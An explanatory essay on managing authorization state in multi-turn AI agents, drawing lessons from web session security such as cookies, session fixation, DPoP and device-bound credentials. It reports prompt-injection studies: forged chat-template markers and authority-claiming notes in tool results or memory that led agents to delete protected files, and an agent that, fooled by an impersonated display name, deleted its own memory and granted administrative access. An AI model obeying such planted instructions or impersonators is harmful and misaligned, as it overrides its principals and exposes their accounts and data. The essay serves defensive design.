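# Authorization state in multi-turn AI agents and what web session security teaches about it

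## Background: how websites and AI agents remember who they are talking to

Authorization state is the facts a computer system keeps about who has logged in, what they may do, what they have approved and until when. Every website with user accounts keeps authorization state, and AI agents need it too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model converses with a person and acts for them through tools, such as a payment system or a calendar. Web developers have been working out how to manage this state since the mid-1990s, and much of their long public record of mistakes and fixes applies to agents.

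For example, a customer named Maria opens a chat with her bank's agent. Each message from her, the model or a tool counts as one turn. At turn 1 she asks for her balance, and at turn 2 the model replies that she has to log in first. At turn 3 she fills in the bank's login form and writes that she has done so. The model requests her balance and recent payments from a tool (turn 4), the tool returns them (turn 5), and the model reports them to her (turn 6). She asks whether her rent has gone out (turn 7), and the model says it has not (turn 8). At turn 9 she asks the agent to pay her landlord $900. She then closes her laptop and returns to the same chat the next day.

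Turn 3 involves authentication, which means establishing which principal is making a request. A principal is the person, organization or program on whose behalf the request is made. Turn 9 involves authorization, which means deciding whether that principal may do a particular thing, in this case whether Maria may send this sum from this account to this payee. A correct password is not enough to decide that, because she might have a daily limit or a joint account that needs a second signature. Session management links the two steps. At turn 9 the bank has to connect the message with the login six turns earlier, and it does this with a session, a series of requests that a system treats as coming from one principal. The system can be wrong about this, since somebody else may have picked up the laptop.

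### Web requests and cookies

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use to exchange messages, as stateless, meaning that a server can interpret each request without reference to earlier ones. Nottingham (2011) had earlier proposed more direct wording to the group that maintains the standard, saying that nobody may assume two requests on the same connection come from the same client. A company's proxy, a machine that forwards web traffic, can send many employees' requests down one connection. Network addresses don't reliably identify clients either, since everyone behind that proxy appears under one address, while a home user may get a new address each time she connects.

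Statelessness keeps servers simple and lets any machine in a pool answer any request. It also made the first online shops awkward to build, because the server could not tell which basket belonged to which shopper. Developers worked around this by writing the basket's contents into the page, in link addresses or hidden form fields. Pressing the Back button then removed the latest items from the basket, and any user could edit the text before sending it back.

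In September 1994, Netscape's Navigator browser offered a better way with cookies, small pieces of data that a server asks the browser to store and return. Lou Montulli, a Netscape engineer, named them and wrote the specification, *Persistent Client State*. The mechanism has hardly changed. In an example from *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the server adds `Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42` to its response, and the browser adds `Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42` to its later requests to that server. Each request is still stateless, but it now carries a label that the server can recognize.

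Their document is the current specification. The IESG (2025), the steering group of the internet's main standards body, approved it 31 years after Netscape's release. According to it, cookies have "many historical flaws that degrade their security and privacy", but the web still depends on them.

### Two places to keep the state

A server can put whatever it likes into a cookie, and two designs have come out of that freedom.

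In the more common design, the cookie holds only a session identifier, a random value that means nothing by itself. The server uses it to look up a session record, which is the authorization state for one session, stored where the user cannot edit it. For an agent, the model must not be able to edit it either. Maria's record might contain her customer number, the time and method of her login, the two accounts she can pay from and her daily limit. Bingler and colleagues give two advantages. A thief who reads the cookie learns no personal data from it, though he may still be able to use it, and nobody can combine state from two different visits. The drawback is that every request requires a lookup in a store that every server in the pool can reach.

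The other design sends the facts themselves to the client and keeps no record on the server. *SCS* (Barbato, Dorigotti and Fossati, 2013) describes a protocol of this kind for devices without a disk, such as home routers, and for groups of servers whose operators prefer to avoid shared storage. Users might try to edit their own permissions, so the design needs integrity protection, a cryptographic check that reveals whether data has changed. The usual tool is a message authentication code, a short tag that the server computes from the data and a secret key. When the data comes back, the server computes the tag again and discards the cookie if the two differ. Without the key, a user cannot make a valid tag for altered data. SCS also encrypts the data so that the client cannot read it.

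A matching tag proves that the server once wrote the data, but not that the data is the latest version. Barbato and colleagues acknowledge that, within the permitted session age, an old cookie passes the check as well as a new one. Revocation, which means ending a permission before it would have expired, is difficult for the same reason. A bank that holds the session record can delete it, but if the data is in Maria's browser instead, the bank has to keep a list of valid or cancelled cookies, which means storing state on the server again.

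### The model keeps nothing between requests

Language models pose the same problem. OpenAI describes each text-generation request to its models as "independent and stateless". By default, developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models must also send the full conversation history with every request, according to Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API*. A chat seems to have memory because ordinary software around the model assembles the context before each new turn. The context is all the text the model receives before it produces that turn.

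Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, put this formally. Write *p* for a message sent to the model and *r* for a response. A conversation is then a list [*p*₁, *r*₁, …, *p*ₙ, *r*ₙ], and the model's next response is a random sample from a distribution that depends on everything before it:

*r*ᵢ₊₁ ~ M(*p*₁ + *r*₁ + … + *p*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ₊₁)

Here M is the model and + joins texts end to end. Maria's login at turn 3 can affect the model's output at turn 10 only through text in the list that mentions it. If someone changes that text, the output can change too.

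Providers will also store the history on the developer's behalf. The developer then sends only the new message and an identifier for what came before. Aleph Alpha's *Multi-Turn Conversations*, a guide from a German AI company, sets out what happens next: the server walks back through the chain of responses, rebuilds the conversation in order, appends the new input and forwards the whole to the model. The model reads everything again, and OpenAI bills the developer for the earlier text each time. (The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, has itself moved to a stateless design.)

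An identifier that retrieves a stored conversation looks much like a session identifier, and a developer could easily confuse the two. But the stored conversation is a transcript, which shows only that someone wrote at turn 3 that she had logged in. Whether the bank checked her password is a separate fact that belongs in the session record.

The context for Maria's chat has several parts, and different people can write to each.

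| Part of the context | Who can write it | In Maria's chat |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The bank's developers | Rules on tone and on when to use the payment tool |
| User turns | Maria, or anyone at her keyboard | The request to pay the landlord |
| Model turns | The model, and any software that holds the history | The report of her balance |
| Tool results | The tool, and anyone whose text the tool fetches | Recent payments, with the references that senders typed |
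| Stored memory | The model or the bank's software, in earlier sessions | A note of the landlord's account number |

According to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, instructions in a system or developer message take precedence over those in a user message. Models learn this ranking in training, so they are likely to follow it but not guaranteed to, whereas a check in the bank's code either passes or fails. The same page says model turns are "presumed" to come from the model, but Anthropic lets developers write earlier model turns themselves, which also makes it possible to forge conversation history.

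The row for tool results can include text written by strangers. Anyone who sends Maria a dollar can choose the payment reference, which becomes part of the context at turn 5. Prompt injection occurs when the model treats such untrusted text as an instruction.

Stored memory is newer. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, that most agents reset when a task ends, but a growing class carries preferences, permissions and credentials from one session to the next. In one of their examples, a stored preference can silently set the default arguments of a later tool call. At a bank, this means that if the agent's note of the landlord's account number is wrong, Maria's rent goes to somebody else.

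### The transfer, step by step

At turn 9, Maria's browser sends her message to the bank's application with the session cookie attached. The application looks up the session record and finds a valid login. It then assembles the context, adds a description of each tool the model may use (the payment tool takes a payee and an amount), and sends everything to the model.

The model's answer, turn 10, is a tool call, a piece of structured text with the name of the tool, the arguments and a reference number. No money has moved yet, because the call still has to be executed. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the developer's own code must execute the call and return the result. *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, a lesson from an Aalto University programming course, describes the same division, in which the model selects a tool and the application validates the request and carries it out.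 The natural place for an authorization check is between the model's proposal and its execution. The bank's code can compare the proposed payment with the permissions in Maria's session record. It can also show her the payee and the sum and store her answer as an approval, a record of her consent to that action. It instructs the payment system only after these checks. The result goes into the list as turn 11, the model receives the whole list again, and at turn 12 it writes that the rent is on its way.

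OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. In its example, a refund tool has no order number parameter because the application knows which order the customer picked from a menu. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but in a bank it also improves security. If the code takes the account to debit from the session record, no text in the context can make the bank debit another customer's account. The payee and the amount come from Maria's own words, so they have to pass through the model, and the bank needs some other way to confirm them.

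This exchange involves three credentials, and the model needs none of them. Maria's browser holds the session cookie. The bank's application holds a key for the payment system and another for the model provider. In OpenAI's sample requests, the key for the model provider is sent in a header line that begins `Authorization: Bearer`. That key authenticates the bank to OpenAI but doesn't identify which of the bank's customers is typing.

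### Tokens and scopes

The word "Bearer" in that header refers to a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it, as a cloakroom ticket does. The provider's key is a bearer token, and in practice so is an ordinary session cookie. The receiving system does not check how the holder got the token, so protection has to come from keeping it secret, giving it a short life and limiting its scope. Scope is the set of actions and resources that a permission covers. If it leaks, a token that can only read the balance of one account does far less harm than one that can also make payments.

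Scopes matter most when the agent belongs to somebody other than the bank. Suppose Maria uses a general-purpose assistant from another company. She should not give it her bank password, and with OAuth, the standard that most large web services use for this purpose, she does not have to. The assistant sends her to the bank's site, where she logs in and agrees to a list of scopes. The bank then issues the assistant an access token, usually a bearer token that lasts minutes or hours, and the assistant attaches it to each request. The bank may also issue a refresh token, which lasts longer and is used only to get a new access token when the old one expires. Maria does not have to be present for this exchange, so the assistant can keep acting for her long after she has closed her laptop.

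In the bank's own chat, the cookie may still be in Maria's browser the next morning, but the bank may well have closed the session record after some minutes without activity. The text of the conversation is kept on a schedule unrelated to the bank's login. OpenAI keeps stored responses for 30 days by default and sets no such limit on items in a conversation object. Threads that Anthropic stores, a feature still in beta, expire five minutes after the last request. When the chat reopens, the context can therefore include the statement at turn 3 that Maria has logged in, even though no session is live. An agent that relies on that statement will serve whoever has opened the laptop.

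## Who has been authenticated: a record outside the conversation

The bank's session record is authorization state because the bank's login code wrote it after checking a password against its own data. Maria typed her statement at turn 3 that she has logged in, and the model may later add a similar one, such as "the user has been verified". These statements are not authorization state because, although they may well be true, they would look exactly the same if they were false.

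The definition therefore has to be a little stricter than before. The authorization state of a session is the set of facts about logins, permissions and approvals that trusted code has written in response to events it observed itself, such as a correct password or a timer running out. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, state the matching rule as an equation. If *I*ₜ is the trusted identity after turn *t*, then

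*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ

for every update that derives only from text by the user or the model. Identity changes only when an authenticator outside the model supplies a validated result.

Their experiment shows how easily a model confuses the two. The user told five chat models that he had helped to build them, and none accepted the claim. He then asked each model to test him with ten questions that a real developer could answer, and to give a verdict. Claude refused. ChatGPT wrote the questions but maintained that his answers could show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote the questions, marked his answers and accepted him as a developer, although the answers drew on public documentation and general engineering knowledge.

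The study tested one staged procedure on five models, so it can't estimate how often models give a false verdict. The false verdict also had little effect on the models' later answers. Qwen and Mistral said, when asked, that it granted no new permissions, and Llama kept refusing requests for keys and server names. The harm would come from an application that copies "verified" from the model's answer into a stored profile or a tool's arguments, where other code treats it as fact.

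### The argument

The case for keeping authorization state outside the context has four premises:

1. The context mixes text from parties with different rights.
2. Any of these parties can write a claim of authority.
3. The model's judgement of who wrote what is probabilistic.
4. An access decision has to hold against someone who is trying to defeat it.

It follows that the decision should rest on a record the model cannot write, and that code should enforce it where the tool runs.

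Strangers can write claims of authority, and filtering these out is hard because an effective instruction need not look official. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 ignored every forged note in the style of an emergency override, but obeyed 81% of notes in the style of polite maintenance notices and 84% of calm requests that claimed no authority.

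### Labels on the messages

Each message in the context has a role attached, and models learn to rank the roles, so the context is not simply a mixture. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the full order as system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool. A model that followed this order perfectly would never let a payment reference override Maria's instructions.

The labels, however, travel in the same stream as the text. Serving software joins the messages into one sequence with special markers at the boundaries, and a stranger can type copies of those markers into text that a tool will fetch. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured the effect on two benchmarks that plant hostile instructions in tool results. Across six openly available models, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded on average 5.18% of the time without forged markers and 32.05% with them. The InjecAgent average roughly tripled,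 from 15.13% to 45.90%. The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, the success rate rose from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5 but hardly changed for Grok-2.

Defenders can block many of these attacks by encoding forged markers as ordinary text. A model reads text as numbered pieces, and each genuine marker has a reserved number, but software on the server can instead encode the same characters as several ordinary pieces. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) did this to forged markers and cut attack success on InjecAgent by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families. In the fourth, success fell by only 8 points because the model still recognized the forged turn from its wording. The researchers also found 67 distinct configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. In 33 of them, the usual software option for this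 encoding does not cover the markers around tool output, which is where agents read text from strangers.

Developers should use the option anyway, but even an unforgeable label would show only a role. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), current systems rank messages by a handful of role labels that training fixes in advance. One of these labels is "user", but none means "customer who logged in with a password at 10:02 and may pay from two accounts".

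Signing every message can show which user sent it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that gives each user a secret key. Every message carries a message authentication code computed over the user's identifier, the session, a fingerprint of the text, a single-use number and the time. The gateway checks the code and records who sent the message, and each later tool call runs with that person's rights. This addresses the concern about mixed sources well because the gateway does the checking and keeps the result in a record outside the conversation, where the agent can neither read nor edit it.

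Labels can also disappear when a conversation grows too long, because many agents then replace its older part with a model-written summary, a step known as compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines systems that work out what an agent may do from what the user asked for. If the user asks about March spending and a planted transaction note contains an instruction to transfer money, such a system refuses the transfer because the user's question doesn't authorize it. After compaction, the same check may treat the model's summary as the user's words. The paper proposes giving the agent the summary but giving the check only the user's own turns, authenticated on arrival and kept unchanged.

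### Training the model to rank its sources

The most serious objection to keeping a record outside the conversation is that it might seem unnecessary if models can be trained to obey the right party almost always.

In *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI study, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to narrow its set of allowed responses one role at a time, in descending rank from system to developer to user to tool. If a role's instructions permit any of the responses still allowed, the model keeps only those responses. Otherwise, it ignores that role's instructions. During training, a second model repeatedly wrote messages from lower-ranked roles to make GPT-5-Mini break this rule, and a short program graded each reply.

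Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the score on an internal prompt-injection test rose from 44% to 100%. Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the model, offering a bounty, usually $510 per task, and letting them revise each attempt. The testers beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained model on 11.7%, or 7.1% when a copy of the model checked its answers. Without the checker, about four attempts in a thousand succeeded against the trained model.

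That is excellent for a rule about tone, but banks are used to a different kind of protection for moving money. A random guess at the 256-bit code in Kodathala's gateway succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Code can have bugs too, and Leong's enforcement code accepted records with future timestamps until a test exposed the flaw. One added line of logic fixed it for every later request, whereas further training can only lower the failure rate. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by style than by role label, which may be one reason the rate stays above zero.

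Even measuring the rate is difficult, because it depends on which deletions are counted. Leong gave agents a file-deletion tool and a memory with two conflicting records, a genuine one that protected a directory and a forged one presented as having the authority to order a clean-up. The test covered 29 hosted models and 50 wordings of the forgery, with 14,294 valid trials. Under the scoring rule fixed in advance, only deletions that named the protected directory counted, and the average rate was 1.21%. Many models had instead deleted the folder above it, which on a real disk would also remove the protected directory. Counting those gives 12.9%, though Leong chose that rule after seeing the data. Counting every deletion gives 20.2%.

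Leong's second version, from October 2026, also withdraws some of the first version's claims. The most striking was that GPT-4.1-mini had recognized forged authority in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files in 99.3%. The recognition score came from a keyword search that counted sentences like "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim" as recognition. In a repeat with 150 trials, two other models acting as judges never agreed that GPT-4.1-mini had called the claim fabricated. Leong also no longer stands by the original total of 256,000 trials, a run in which breaches of a combined defence rose to 60%, or the use of 1.21% as a headline figure on its own.

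### Averages and attackers

Attackers repeat what works, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed. A small percentage might be tolerable if failures were random, since a bank already accepts some fraud and nearly all messages in Maria's chat come from Maria. But in Leong's tests, o4-mini obeyed one fixed wording in 98% of trials, while its average over the 50 varied wordings was 12.0%, counting deletions of the parent folder. Part of the gap arises because the fixed wording named the directory, but an attacker would still choose that wording.

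The argument covers only actions that release money, data or control. An agent that gives out branch opening hours makes no access decision and needs no record.

### What an outside check costs

Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds of added delay per decision, too little to be a real objection to the gateway. Across 15 models and eight attack scenarios, the models alone refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded. Kodathala designed both the gateway and the test, and this result follows almost directly from the gateway's rules, so it shows mainly that the code applies them correctly.

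A stronger objection is that the gateway is too rigid. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it stopped all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also stopped one legitimate payment to a new recipient. The same rule would block Maria's first payment to her landlord. Leong also tried a cruder rule that judged requests only by the type of source, and it blocked every legitimate privileged request from a user. A bank can reduce this problem by asking Maria to confirm a new payee instead of refusing the payment.

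The check also has to be on the only route to the tool. In two of Kodathala's trials, the agent software left its built-in tools enabled, and the model used those without going through the gateway.

Leong's version of an outside check passed its functional tests. In 1,350 trials, it rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before they reached a model, and it blocked all 83 attempts to delete files outside the permitted folder. Legitimate deletions went through in 120 of 150 trials, or 144 with a longer limit on the models' output. But when a properly signed record carried a hostile instruction and the agent held a valid permission for the folder, the agent deleted the files in 31 of 42 trials. The check established who signed the record and what the agent was allowed to access, but not whether anyone wanted the deletion. The same problem arises when one agent relays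 another's approval.

### The session record

Abbas and Xu recommend storing a role together with its issuer, assurance and expiry, in fields that generated text cannot change. A fuller record for a bank has seven:

- **Principal:** the customer number, or nothing before login.
- **Method:** how the principal authenticated.
- **Time:** when that happened.
- **Assurance level:** how strongly the method ties the session to the principal. A password alone ranks below a password plus a confirmation on a registered phone.
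- **Scopes:** the permitted actions and accounts, with any limits.
- **Expiry:** when the record stops counting.
- **Version:** a number that goes up with every change.

For Maria's chat, with a fixed expiry for simplicity, the record develops like this:

| Moment | Principal | Method and time | Assurance | Scopes | Expiry | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 1–2 | None | None | None | Public information | 10:15 | 1 |
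| Turn 3, login form | Customer 48213 | Password, 10:02 | Basic | Read two accounts; pay up to $2,000 a day, each payment confirmed | 10:17 | 2 |
| Turns 4–9 | No change | No change | No change | No change | 10:17 | 2 |
| After turn 10, Maria confirms in the bank's app | Customer 48213 | Password, 10:02; app, 10:07 | Higher | As before, with one $900 payment to the landlord confirmed | 10:17 | 3 |
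| Turn 11, payment made | Customer 48213 | Password, 10:02; app, 10:07 | Higher | Read two accounts; pay up to $1,100 more today, each payment confirmed | 10:17 | 4 |
| Next day | None | None | None | Public information | New | 1, in a new record |

Most turns do not change the record. If Maria had said at turn 3 that she had logged in, but had not filled in the form, the second row would be the same as the first. Her request at turn 9 does not change the record either, because asking for a payment does not grant permission for one.

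The version number lets the payment code detect changes made elsewhere. Suppose a bank employee freezes one of the accounts while the confirmation screen is open. The freeze changes the version number, so Maria's approval now refers to an older version, and the payment code checks her permissions again before paying.

The model still needs some of this information to hold a sensible conversation, so the application can put a copy into the context, such as a line saying that the customer has logged in and can pay from two accounts. The payment code never reads that copy. If the copy is out of date or someone has tampered with it, the model may give a confused answer, but the copy cannot authorize a payment.

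### Passwords and codes

The record has no field for the password, which went straight from the bank's form to the login code. If Maria had typed it into the chat, it would have become part of the context. The application would have sent it to the model provider with every later turn, and it might have stayed in a stored transcript for weeks. It would also have been in the same context as the payment references, where a planted instruction could lead the model to repeat the password in an answer or a tool call.

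Training offers only partial protection here. The tasks in *IH-Challenge* include guarding PINs and passwords in the prompt, and the paid testers' 11.7% success rate comes from the same family of tasks. The bank would gain nothing either, because the model can't check a password unless the bank also puts the correct one into the context. A one-time code is valid for less time, but anyone who reads it while it is valid can use it.

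Similar reasoning applies to the keys an agent needs for other services. In Kodathala's design, the agent refers to a key by name, and the gateway inserts the real value only after authorizing the call, so an attacker who takes over the agent's machine finds no long-lived keys there.

### A name and a postcode

*τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, includes a policy for verifying a customer's identity. The customer must correctly give any two of her date of birth, email address, phone number and address, and a name or user number does not count. A customer who phones the bank's voice agent and gives only her name and postcode would fail this check.

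Under the policy, the model looks up the customer's details, compares them with the caller's answers, and then calls a tool to log the verification, so the log records only the model's own judgment. The private details also enter the context before anyone has verified the caller, and only an instruction stops the model from revealing them. It would be safer for the model to ask the same questions but pass the answers to a checking tool that limits the number of tries, returns only "match" or "no match", and writes the session record itself.

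Even then, the assurance level should be low, because a former partner or anyone with a leaked customer file could answer all four questions. The agent might tell the caller when her card will arrive, but it should not make a payment until she confirms it on her registered phone.

A record kept outside the conversation is only as reliable as the authentication that creates it. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a 2025 flaw in ServiceNow, a business software platform. The platform's account-linking code, rather than a language model, decided who a user was, and it accepted an email address plus a secret that was the same everywhere. Anyone who knew an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator.

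### A phone that changes hands

Halfway through the chat, Maria gives her phone to her son, who asks the agent to send him $50. The record still names Maria, which is correct under its rules because nothing the bank can observe has changed. Signing each message would not help, because the phone holds the key and would sign his messages too. The policy in *τ-Knowledge*, which requires only one verification per conversation, would let him continue.

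The model may detect something that the code cannot, for example if the boy writes that his mother has gone to the kitchen. The application can use this by letting the model restrict or end a session, but never extend it. This is looser than Abbas and Xu's rule, under which text changes nothing, but at worst a false alarm makes Maria log in again. The bank still has to ask for fresh proof at the time of payment, preferably a fingerprint or a PIN, because the boy already has the unlocked phone.

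### A group chat

In a shared channel, the label "user" applies to everyone. Kolhe, who works for the identity-software vendor Okta, retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer (CFO) adds an agent to a company channel, where it runs with her permissions. When a junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, the agent opens files the CFO is allowed to read, and everyone in the channel learns the chief executive's salary.

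The agent's actions should depend on the rights of the person who requests them, so the application has to attach an authenticated sender to each message. Its answers should depend on who will read them, so if *R*(*m*) is the set of documents that member *m* may see, the agent may draw only on the intersection of *R*(*m*) over all members. Kolhe would apply this limit before retrieval, so that the salary file never enters the context.

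Under this rule, one trainee in the channel limits what the agent can say to everyone there, although the agent can reply privately when someone needs more. New members also cause a problem, because someone who joins tomorrow can usually scroll back to what the agent wrote today. Existing designs do not always fit groups. Kodathala's gateway ties a session to the first user who sends a verified message and rejects anyone else, so a channel would need a separate session for each member.

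### A claim to be an administrator

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week study in which researchers tried to mislead working agents. One tester changed his Discord display name to that of the agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent refused him after comparing his account number, which does not change with the display name. He then opened a private channel, where the agent had no memory of the earlier attempt and relied on his display name and tone. It deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave him administrative access.

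The account number was a usable identifier. Ordinary code would have compared it in both channels, but the agent compared it in only one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) summarizes another case from the study, in which two agents rightly distrusted a suspicious email but then asked the possibly hijacked account to confirm that it was genuine.

Claims of special permission can be especially effective at getting a model to break its instructions. In one of Leong's comparisons, the system instructions allowed only reading, and the user asked for files to be deleted. When a stored note said that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, the models deleted the files in 53 of 150 trials. When a note of the same length instead gave a practical reason for the deletion, they never deleted them. Nearly all the deletions came from an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, which deleted the files in all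 50 of its trials. GPT-5.1 did so in three trials and GPT-5.5 in none.

When a user tells the bank's agent "I'm an administrator", the agent can reply with a link to the staff login. If the login succeeds, the bank's code creates a new session record with scopes from the staff directory. Until then, the user keeps the rights in the current record, and the agent doesn't need to decide whether the claim is true.

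## Session identifiers and the person behind them

A session record is useful only if the bank can match each new message to the right record. Binding is whatever ties a request to the principal who logged in. On most websites, the identifier in the session cookie does this. The server treats whoever sends Maria's identifier as Maria, because it never observes her directly. This is secure only if nobody else could have guessed the identifier, copied it, or known it before she logged in, and attackers have managed all three.

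### Guessing

Some early sites numbered their sessions in order, so a customer who looked at her own cookie could work out somebody else's. The fix is to draw the identifier from a random number generator built for cryptography. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, has a formula for how long an attacker should expect to search before hitting any valid session:

expected time = (2^B + 1) / (2 × A × S)

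Here B is the number of unpredictable bits in the identifier, A is the number of guesses per second, and S is the number of valid sessions. At 10,000 guesses a second against 100,000 sessions, the denominator is 2 × 10⁹. With 64 bits, the numerator is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which gives 9.2 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 292 years. With 32 bits, the attacker needs about two seconds.

The formula is exact for a single session if the attacker never repeats a guess. With many sessions, the exact average is (2^B + 1) / (A × (S + 1)), about twice as long, so the formula is conservative. A more common mistake is to read B as the length of the identifier. A long identifier that a program derives from the clock may have very few unpredictable bits.

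### Theft

A random identifier can still be stolen, and because it is a bearer token, whoever holds it can use it. In October 2010 the developer Eric Butler released Firesheep, an extension for the Firefox browser, to draw attention to this. Many large sites, including Facebook, encrypted the login page but not the pages after it. This protected the password, but on a café's open Wi-Fi the session cookie was sent in plain text with every click. Firesheep listed the people nearby whose cookies it had picked up, and double-clicking a name opened the site as that person. Three months later, Facebook offered encryption for the whole visit, and in 2013 it made this the default for everyone.

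Besides encrypting every page, a server can add two attributes to the cookie. `Secure` makes the browser send it only over encrypted connections. `HttpOnly` hides it from scripts, so a malicious script in the page can't copy the cookie, although it can still send requests. Chat pages particularly need `HttpOnly` because they display text from the model and from strangers, which could contain such a script.

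### Fixation

*Session Fixation Vulnerability in Web-based Applications*, published in December 2002 by Mitja Kolšek of the Slovenian security company ACROS, describes an attack that doesn't require guessing or stealing a session identifier. The attacker gets a valid identifier from the site and arranges for the victim's browser to use it. When the victim logs in, the server marks that session as hers, and the attacker already knows the identifier. Longer identifiers don't help, because the server gave the attacker the value.

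The fix is to issue a new identifier at login and cancel the old one. The new identifier goes only to the browser where the victim typed her password. In Maria's chat, the bank should therefore replace her cookie at turn 3, even though the conversation continues.

However, a new cookie does not remove the earlier turns from the conversation. Turns 1 and 2 came from someone the bank had not yet identified, and an attacker who used session fixation could have written them. A cautious bank would start a new context after login, or at least ensure that no request made before login leads to an action after it.

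### Credentials tied to a key

Encryption and `HttpOnly` can't protect a cookie from malware on the user's computer. Programs called infostealers copy cookies from the browser's files and memory and send them to criminals, who use or sell them. According to *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), Google's announcement of a different approach, no software-only measure reliably prevents this on any operating system. Sender-constrained credentials are designed assuming that thieves will sometimes copy a token. Whoever uses the token must also sign a message to prove they hold a private key, which stays with the original client. The server checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't make signatures.

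For OAuth tokens, Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify how this works:

1. The client creates a key pair and signs its request for a token.
2. The authorization server issues a token tied to the client's public key.
3. With every later request, the client sends a newly signed proof. It covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
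4. The receiving server refuses the request if the signature doesn't match the key tied to the token.

Suppose Maria's general-purpose assistant holds such a token for her bank. The assistant's software can keep the private key out of the context, so an attacker who tricks the model into revealing the token can't use it without the key. (A token should also name the service it is for.) But the software will sign any call the model proposes, including one suggested by a planted instruction. Fett and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in web applications, where a malicious script can use the key without copying it. They see no feasible defence at this level and put the problem out of scope. The signature also does not cover the request body, which would normally contain the payee and the amount. The design relies on the encrypted connection to protect them.

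Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) apply the idea to ordinary cookies, with fewer signatures. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* describes the steps. After login, the site asks the browser to register. Chrome creates a key pair, protects the private key in the computer's security chip and sends the site the public key. The site then issues a short-lived cookie. When that cookie is about to expire, the site challenges Chrome to prove it still has the private key, and issues a new cookie if it does. A thief can use a stolen cookie until it expires but cannot renew it.

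Deployment of DBSC is recent and uneven. Chrome 146 made it publicly available on Windows in April 2026, and Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* describes a gradual rollout on Macs from version 147. According to Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), Google turned it on by default for its business customers in May, and administrators cannot turn it off. Personal Google accounts can use it too. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant drop in session theft among protected sessions but give no figure.

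Outside Google, the web-security monitoring service Report URI has offered DBSC at every login since September 1. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) reports that DBSC protected 67.7% of active sessions three weeks later. Most of the service's users are developers and security professionals, so a bank should expect a different share. *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the hosting company Vercel began a slow rollout in November because some applications that connect through OAuth needed special handling. *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core* (Balliauw, 2026) introduces the experimental server-side version in Microsoft's .NET 11.

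Browser support for DBSC has large gaps. When the login-software company Corbado checked on October 3, 2026, Microsoft's Edge supported it, but Mozilla opposed it for Firefox, Apple had announced nothing for Safari, and no browser supported it on Android phones or iPhones. Browsers without support fall back to an ordinary cookie, which makes DBSC easy to add but means that a customer on her phone gets no benefit. A bank's own phone app can use DPoP instead, since installed apps often have protected storage for keys. According to WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), the social network Bluesky requires DPoP, and FAPI 2.0, a security profile for open banking, accepts it as one of two methods.

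### Sessions in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, repeated much of this history in under two years. In its 2025 version, a server could give each client a session identifier, which the client sent back in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header. The identifier closely resembles a session cookie, so a developer might assume that whoever sent it had logged in. The project's security guidance for that version forbade servers to use sessions for authentication. It required a server with user accounts to verify every request separately and to use random session identifiers.

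The guidance also recommended storing session data under a combined key, `<user_id>:<session_id>`, with the user ID taken from the verified access token. If a thief sent Maria's session identifier with his own token, the server would look for that session under his user ID and find nothing.

Not all software followed this advice. Alexander (2026) points out in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that the project's Python toolkit chose the session from the identifier alone, without checking that the user making the request had created it. Any other logged-in user who got hold of an identifier could take over the session.

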